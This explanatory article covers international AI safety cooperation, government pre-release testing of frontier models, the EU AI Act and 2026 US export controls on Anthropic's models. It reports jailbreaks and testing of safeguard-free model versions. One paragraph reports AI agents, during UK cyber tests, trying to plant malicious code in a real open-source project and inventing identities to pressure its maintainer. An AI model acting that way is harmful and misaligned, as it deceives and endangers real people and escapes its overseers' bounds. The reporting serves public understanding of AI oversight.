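# International AI safety cooperation and how countries gain access to frontier research

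## Who does frontier AI research and how governments cooperate on its safety

International AI safety cooperation is the work governments do together to find out what advanced AI systems can do and to limit the harm they might cause. It takes place through summits, a ten-member network of government testing bodies, and agreements between two governments or between a government and a company. Officials usually explain it by pointing out that the risks cross borders. Governments also cooperate because a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models, and most governments have nothing comparable to study. The companies' staff know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and which of its abilities they tried to block. Officials elsewhere get the same access to the finished product as any other customer, unless somebody agrees to show them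 more.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments adopted a version of this definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published in November 2023 and which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, a model can stop being a frontier model as newer ones surpass it. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold that lawyers can apply more easily, singling out models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that almost all the developers of such models were American in 2024 and that governments had not agreed on what "frontier" means.

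An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), the ten-member group mentioned above, defines it as "a set of tasks presented to a model". Much of the difficulty lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a chemistry test may lack the knowledge, the testers may have worded the question badly, or the model may be refusing because of its safeguards, the measures that developers install to stop users from extracting harmful information. Testers who cannot tell these cases apart will misjudge the model's ability.

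In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer offers it to customers, while the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. Outsiders depend most on the developer at this stage, because they can't test an unreleased model without its help.

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its official name. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 to give their governments the technical ability to evaluate cutting-edge models, TIME reported. CSIS describes their three functions as research, testing and guidance for industry, and says a single government body rarely performs all three.

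### Five things that "access" can mean

Announcements about AI cooperation often mention "access" without specifying what it is access to. The word can refer to at least five things, and a country can have plenty of one without having any of another.

| Kind of access | Example | Who can grant it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of a model | A cyber agency sends test questions through the service that paying customers use | The developer, within the law of its home country |
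| Deeper technical access: weights, training details, versions without safeguards | A safety institute receives a version that does not refuse dangerous questions, and measures what it knows about pathogens | The developer, within the same law |
| Unpublished findings | An institute sends a partner abroad test results that it has not made public | Whoever ran the test, subject to any promise of confidentiality |
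| People | A researcher spends a year on secondment at another country's institute | The two employers |
| Money or computing power | A university team abroad wins a grant or time on a public supercomputer | Governments, foundations and developers |

A tester who can only use a model, without deeper technical access, has to trust that the company is serving it properly. The Network's guidance warns that commercial providers may vary what they offer, such as how much text a model can take in at once, and that a badly configured model can behave differently in ways that overall scores do not reveal. It advises testers to compare their results with published ones, including the developer's own, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible, but it means outsiders rely partly on the company's numbers to check their own work. The guidance also acknowledges that there is no robust way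 to avoid unintended refusals. A version without safeguards would remove much of that problem, but only the developer can supply one for a closed model.

Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can run and study these models. The Network's first joint test, in 2024, used one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But outsiders cannot learn from the weights how the developer trained the model or what its staff found in their own tests.

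The Network's members have not settled what evaluators should share and what they should keep to themselves, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Sharing methods lets others check a result, but it can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for information such as test data on biological weapons and techniques for defeating safeguards.

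A government may not learn what it needs to know even if it has generous access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) starts from major AI companies' commitments to let outside evaluators into their operations and examines how to make the evaluators' results useful.

### From Bletchley to the Network

The cooperation began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU, and ten companies and company divisions, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, met to discuss testing. China was not part of this group.

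The UK government's record of that session, *Safety Testing* (2023), covers tests before and after deployment, secondments, joint research and common methods, which are most of the ideas that governments have pursued since. It also divides responsibilities between countries. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Countries where a company would only deploy the model were to receive results when governments could share them "safely, securely and appropriately". The text reserves those countries' right to protect their own citizens but gives them no claim on the model. This division matters a great deal for everyone outside the United States, because most frontier developers at the session were American and the arrangement therefore gave the US government a central role from the start.

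Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit and promised to help other countries build up their own capability.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, again published by the UK government, and declared an ambition to form an international network. The statement lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, building evaluations together and monitoring incidents. CSIS pointed out that it set no specific goals or mechanisms.

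The Network's membership changed before its first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become initial members, and in September 2024 US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed Kenya as the last one. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France is represented both directly and through the EU, while Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU. China, India and Brazil attended Bletchley but are not members.

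The United States chaired the founding meeting, which opened in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Governments and philanthropies made new pledges of more than $11 million for research, according to the *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. The members set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

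By the following summer some members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes wanted to rename it. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of South Korea's institute says that members discussed the change at a meeting in Canada but dropped it because several objected. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The coordinator helps shape the joint work and leads the drafting of guidance.

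The members met in Seoul again in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document. They plan to focus next on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What the new names signalled

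Britain was the first to drop the word "safety", and the Network was the last. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (the UK institute for short). In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better matched its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the government's press release, quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's scope, but it still covered the most severe kinds of misuse.

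The United States went further in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* only partly supports this reading, because the US centre still tests models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Its international duties are plainly competitive. It is to assess adversaries' AI systems, guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and help secure American dominance of international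 standards.

The United States brought that mandate into the Network. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the US centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests there. Other members presumably advocate for their own interests too, but most frontier AI developers are in the United States.

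The Network's new purpose is narrower than its 2024 mission statement. The founders wrote that their institutes aim to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to minimize harm. The press release of December 2025 does not contain the word "risk" and focuses on trust and adoption. The guidance of July 2026 covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something they could not otherwise do. These tests are the most closely related to the dangers that governments met at Bletchley to discuss. The members say that they may cover them later, and shared methods of measurement were part of the plan from the start. It is a reasonable guess that a technical purpose also made it easier for the American administration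 to stay in the Network.

The US centre has since changed again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) sets out. By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Foreign partners therefore can't read its new findings unless they are on good enough terms with the centre for it to share them.

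### Who is bound by what

A multilateral forum such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes lets several governments compare methods and occasionally run joint tests. It does not bind its members, so a member that keeps a finding to itself breaks no rule. The Network's mission statement (2024) uses the words "plan" and "intend" for what members will do, and qualifies each of its four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A forum also has no frontier model of its own that it could show to others.

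Two governments can share more detail because each knows exactly who will receive it. They could sign a treaty, which would bind them under international law, but safety institutes normally use a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation without legal force. The United States and Britain signed one in April 2024, before the Network existed, and Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France. A memorandum can commit an institute to share its methods, staff and own results, but it does not commit companies that did not sign it.

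To get access to an unreleased model, a government needs an agreement with the developer. These agreements are also voluntary, which is how the US Department of Commerce describes the ones it tells the US centre to make. A company that signs one has reasons to keep to it, including its reputation and the free expertise of government testers, but it can decline to sign the next one.

Only legislation changes this. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the largest models if they sell in Europe, wherever they are based. Laws can also restrict access. Export controls, for example, require a company to get a government licence before it gives foreigners a product or technology.

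Many of these arrangements depend on the US centre, which had no law establishing it in the summer of 2026. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had joined a call in October 2024 for Congress to pass one. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a House committee advanced such a bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can change the centre's duties by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025, and its foreign partners have no say.

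## How a government gets to test a new model

Like the US centre, the UK institute can't compel developers to share a new model and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Even so, it has tested models before release since early 2024, and its staff have described the process in enough detail for an outsider to follow it from start to finish.

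The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, an article from April 2026, put the institute's public funding at £100 million but did not say over what period. In July 2026, the British science and technology ministry, to which the institute belongs, reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026). That total includes models that were already on sale. The Decoder gave an older count of at least 16 models, only three of which the institute had seen before their public launch.

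Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden question. The 62,000 vulnerabilities Beaumont also reports came from a separate exercise with the company Grey Swan, in which testers attacked AI agents.

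### The agreement with the developer

Testing before release starts with the developer's consent. DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers. Beaumont mentions a research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. Those last three each committed to work with the institute as part of a broader memorandum of understanding with the British government. Microsoft formed a partnership with the institute in May 2026 on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience, according to the institute's publications list.

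The broader memoranda probably help, because a company that wants other things from the British government has a reason to keep cooperating with the government's testers, regardless of how good the tests are.

The institute also has to choose which models to test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the institute concentrates on models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and uses the computing power used to train them as a rough guide. Its staff acknowledge that this approach could miss other risky systems.

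### What the testers receive

Outside testers often get only "black-box" access, which means they can send a model questions and read its answers but can't look inside it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers provide and proposes three levels of access, partly because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The Code is a voluntary guide to how developers can comply with the AI Act.

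| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When the level might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, black-box | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| 2, grey-box | Also some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
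| 3, white-box | Full access to the internals, and the option of training the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The level of access affects what testers can find. With black-box access, they might ask a model a hundred chemistry questions and count the right answers, but the count varies by chance from one run to the next. If they can also see the probabilities, they can measure how close the model came to the right answer on each question, so chance matters less. Further training can bring out knowledge that questions alone would not, for instance by removing the model's tendency to refuse.

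The UK institute asks for both the version that customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also asks to switch the remaining safeguards on and off, train the model further through the company's interface, talk regularly with the company's own testers, and see their results. Charnock and colleagues class access to a helpful-only version as black-box access, so a developer can let a government measure a model's most dangerous knowledge without revealing how the model works inside.

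Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Testers who see a model's probabilities may be able to work out design details that competitors would like to know, such as its size. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with interfaces that keep the weights out of reach, confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of what each tester did. They also infer from companies often volunteering for outside testing that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is weak, because the companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access.

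### How long they have

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks to test a model. In 2025, the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the institute was by then two years old and had worked with Anthropic before.

The institute's own plans allow more time than that. It sorts its tests into three tiers and moves to the next one when the results are worrying or surprising. The first tier is automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. In the second, which takes one to two weeks, people examine individual successes and failures, look for new ways round the safeguards and try to draw out more of the model's ability. The third brings in a full team of outside specialists and can take several weeks. On these figures, a week is enough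 to run the first tier but not to follow up on the results.

The institute designs its experiments and drafts its reports before the model arrives, including the kinds of claim it expects to make, so that staff then only have to run the tests and fill in the results. This also makes it harder to choose a method afterwards that makes the model look better or worse. In 2024 the institute was also still considering doing most of the work on an earlier version that closely resembles the final model. It called the question of how close the two versions need to be an open scientific one.

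### Security conditions

A developer that shares an unreleased model trusts the testers with a commercial secret. The institute divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and only those who need to know about an exercise have access to it. It uses one code name for the company and another for the exercise, so a message sent to the wrong person reveals little. Security specialists regularly try to break into the institute's systems to find weak points.

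The institute has its own secrets to protect, so it asks companies to guarantee that they will not record its test questions. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model to do well on them. The institute also tries to tell companies enough for them to trust a result without revealing its full method.

In the summer of 2026, during routine cyber tests at the AI Security Institute, AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. They also invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting the code, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The institute found and disclosed the incident itself, and on 1 October it described changes to its test environment and the work that remained. Any developer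 or government deciding whether to lend the institute a dangerous model will now want to know about those changes.

### The tests, the report and what the public sees

There are four main kinds of test. In automated tests, the model answers questions and a second model grades the answers against a marking guide written by experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring real danger, but they are slow, and the institute says it cannot run them for every subject.

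The institute then reports to the developer, ideally before release, but it can't block the release. techUK (2024), the trade association for Britain's technology industry, stressed that the institute is not a regulator and does not label systems safe or unsafe. The institute says it avoids such labels partly because the science of evaluation is too young to support them. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touched on national security.

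The AI Security Institute publishes only part of its results. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and leaves out commercial secrets and anything that bears on national security. Sometimes it publishes averages. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed half of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Such averages show the trend but not how any particular company's model performed. For some important models, the institute publishes a separate account, as it did in April 2026.

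### Claude Mythos Preview in Britain

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because it thought the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

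The UK institute also had access to the model. It published its test results on the Monday after the announcement, so its testers had either started beforehand or worked very fast. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on what it found.

The AI Security Institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, the model had to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed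 an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These numbers depend on how much the testers were willing to spend. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. An institute with the same access but a smaller budget would have measured lower performance from the same model.

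The institute's testers directed Mythos Preview to attack a simulated company and gave it access to the network. The company had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore judged that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems, but could not say how it would do against good defences. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

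Some of these findings were out of date within about a month. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, completed the attack on the company network in six of ten attempts and the attack on the industrial site in three of ten. Officials who had been able to test the model only once, in April, would still have believed that it could not complete the industrial attack.

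Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets out their case, including the point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. The UK institute could assess both companies' claims independently because it had tested both models. It found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks.

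### The EU's search for the same model

Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in the EU about Mythos in April, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder. The talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but the agency could not test it. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, was in regular contact with Anthropic but would not say whether it had access.

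The office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that the talks had not led to access, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Sioli nevertheless described the office's "analysis of the model", which must have relied on what others had published or told it. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the Parliament and staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came too late.

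Meanwhile, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's discussions, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help protect European institutions, utilities and infrastructure. LaCasse saw this as commercial rivalry, with competitors presenting themselves as alternatives while Anthropic hesitated. If so, a government may do better when several companies have models of similar strength, since each can gain by being more helpful than the others.

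Anthropic changed its position at the end of May, almost eight weeks after the announcement. It told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make ENISA the first EU agency with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The offer still depended on arrangements to keep the model secure on the European side, and an ENISA source told Pisonero Hernández that nothing was confirmed (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

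*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, lists ENISA among the organisations that had access by 17 June. By then the US government had ordered Anthropic to take its newest models offline worldwide, three days after their release. CEPS said that Europe had been waiting for access and that Washington had shown it could block that access overnight.

A place in Project Glasswing also gave less access than Britain had. The programme is for defenders who want to find flaws in their own software. It does not necessarily include a version of the model without safeguards, the company's internal results or conversations with its testers, all of which the UK institute asks for.

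### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU is unusual in having a law that lets it require access to models instead of asking for it. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. Those that signed the Code of Practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, must complete this work two weeks before they put a model on the EU market, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. The Commission can also require a developer to make a model available for officials to evaluate, and can fine a developer that refuses.

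The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

These powers may not have helped with Mythos Preview. Laura Caroli, a researcher who worked on drafting the Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. CMS adds that Anthropic could probably have relied on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale. However, the EU's guidelines treat a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. Stan says the new powers cover evaluation before release, which would help with a model intended for European customers.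 But if CMS is right, the law is weakest for models that developers consider too dangerous to sell.

The Commission has started to use its powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies received them and that a company can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers.

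A request for information produces documents and answers, but testing requires the model itself. None of these accounts describes the Commission demanding a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would protect European customers and hurt the company, but it would not show officials what the model can do.

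The Commission also needs people who can make use of a model. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The whole AI Office had more than 125, but it had struggled to hire in the autumn of 2025. Senior posts were empty, pay scales were rigid, and candidates took other jobs while they waited for a decision. CEPS wants the office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report.

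### How the three routes compare

These cases show three ways for a government to reach a closed model.

| Route | Who used it | What it brought | What can block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's goodwill | ENISA with Anthropic, the Commission with OpenAI | An offer, after weeks of asking or unprompted | The company or Washington |
| A signed agreement with a developer | The UK institute | Repeated tests, some before release | The company or Washington |
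| Legal power | The Commission | A right to demand a model, and so far answers to questions | A model that is not on the EU market, or a shortage of testers |

In ordinary times, a signed agreement is probably safer than goodwill, because the two sides settle security and confidentiality once rather than for every model. ENISA had to begin that negotiation after Anthropic had already offered it a place. But Britain's agreements did not protect it in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An official justified the request by saying, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

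Of the three routes, only legal power works without the company's consent. It is also the slowest and least tested, and it requires a market that developers would not want to lose. The EU has such a market, but developers might stop selling in a smaller country that passed the same law.

### Did technical staff earn Britain its access?

A common explanation of Britain's position is that it invested early in people who understand the technology. The Decoder argues that Europe was left out because it lacked a counterpart on the same technical level. Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it was not generally unwilling to cooperate. Britain had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and could pay them more than the usual civil service rates. Beaumont similarly writes that developers keep working with the institute because its evaluations are rigorous. As a director,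 Beaumont has an interest in saying so, but the explanation makes sense. A company with only a few days to spare before a launch will prefer testers who are likely to find something it missed.

The order of events fits this explanation less well. By 5 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the AI Security Institute had hired 23 researchers since October and had begun testing models before release. It had just over 30 researchers in May, when it connected the companies' "real engagement" with the testing agreement at Bletchley. The political agreement and a small team therefore came first, and most of the hundred specialists credited with earning the access arrived after it. However, Britain had funded a predecessor of the institute before the summit, and the government was hiring researchers while it courted companies, so the effects of expertise and politics are hard to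 separate.

Ties with the companies also seem to matter in their own right. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits "close working relationships" with developers for Britain's part in fixing weaknesses before models were widely used. The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere cover more than safety testing, and the institute announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the developers, in May 2024.

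The best evidence on Washington's role is the interruption in September, when the institute lost its early access even though its staff were as skilled as before. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Access returned after 17 days, when the Trump administration reversed its request, as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported. Expertise was therefore not enough without Washington's consent. Britain's closeness to the United States did not prevent the request, although it may have helped to end it quickly.

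ENISA's experience suggests that the prospect of enforcement may also influence access. ENISA received its offer after weeks of public pressure and two months before the Commission could start issuing fines. Regnier had already said that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began. Nobody has shown that this changed Anthropic's mind, but it gave the company a good reason to settle the matter before the deadline.

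Britain's staff probably explain why developers keep coming back and how much it learns from each model, but politics probably mattered more in getting initial access. Hiring evaluators therefore looks risky for a government without Britain's connections, since they may never see an unreleased model. They could still test open-weight models, the best of which are not far behind. In 2026 the UK institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

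## How the United States controls foreign access to American models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a legally binding order to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's two most capable models, but American users lost access too. In September the White House interrupted Britain's early access to new models with only a request.

### The voluntary process of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for examining frontier models before release (S&P Global, 2026). A developer could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early. The period was reportedly 90 days before lobbying shortened it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

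The order also explicitly avoids a licensing regime, in which a company would need the government's permission to release a model. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* credits this to David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, who feared the biggest companies would end up controlling such a regime.

The order called for a framework without providing one. More than three weeks later, OpenAI executives said in a briefing that it still did not exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. So when Anthropic and the government fell out during that time, they had no agreed procedure to follow.

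### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, which anyone could use, passed questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 answered more of these questions and was open only to approved organisations.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by letter that the company now needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no quick way of telling which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

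An unnamed administration official gave Axios the fullest explanation of the order. The official said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

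The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny the report at a congressional hearing in July. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to the US centre.

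Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already public. The government had not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The only detailed public description of the jailbreak at that point therefore came from Anthropic, which had the most reason to play it down.

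The UK institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. The EU lost access within days of Anthropic offering it.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 institutions, all American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, the weaker of the two products, so it remained unavailable for longer.

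On 30 June Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreigners did not automatically get access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still working out with the government which international partners could have it. The UK institute had it again by July. AISI (2026), an article about the incident in which models attacked a real software project during the institute's tests, identifies Mythos 5 as the model behind the most serious attempt.

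According to Axios' official, the restrictions were meant to protect American systems first. When they ended, the explanations concerned the model and the company instead. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place", and later that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* likewise says that the company had added safeguards. These accounts do not show whether anyone had made American systems safer in those 18 days. The order may have slowed that work, since American defenders could not use Mythos 5 for the first two weeks.

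### The legal basis

Export controls usually work through published lists of products and buyers. An "is-informed" letter is faster. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedentedly broad because it covered every foreigner in the world.

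These letters are also quick because fewer people have to agree to them. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Other agencies did not review this letter.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

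The second provision fits awkwardly because it concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown, a law firm, knows of no precedent for using it against everyone else. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the rule was written with Russian and Chinese spies in mind, and it was used to require a licence for a Canadian programmer or a British government tester.

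The larger legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The government's position requires two steps, both of which were new.

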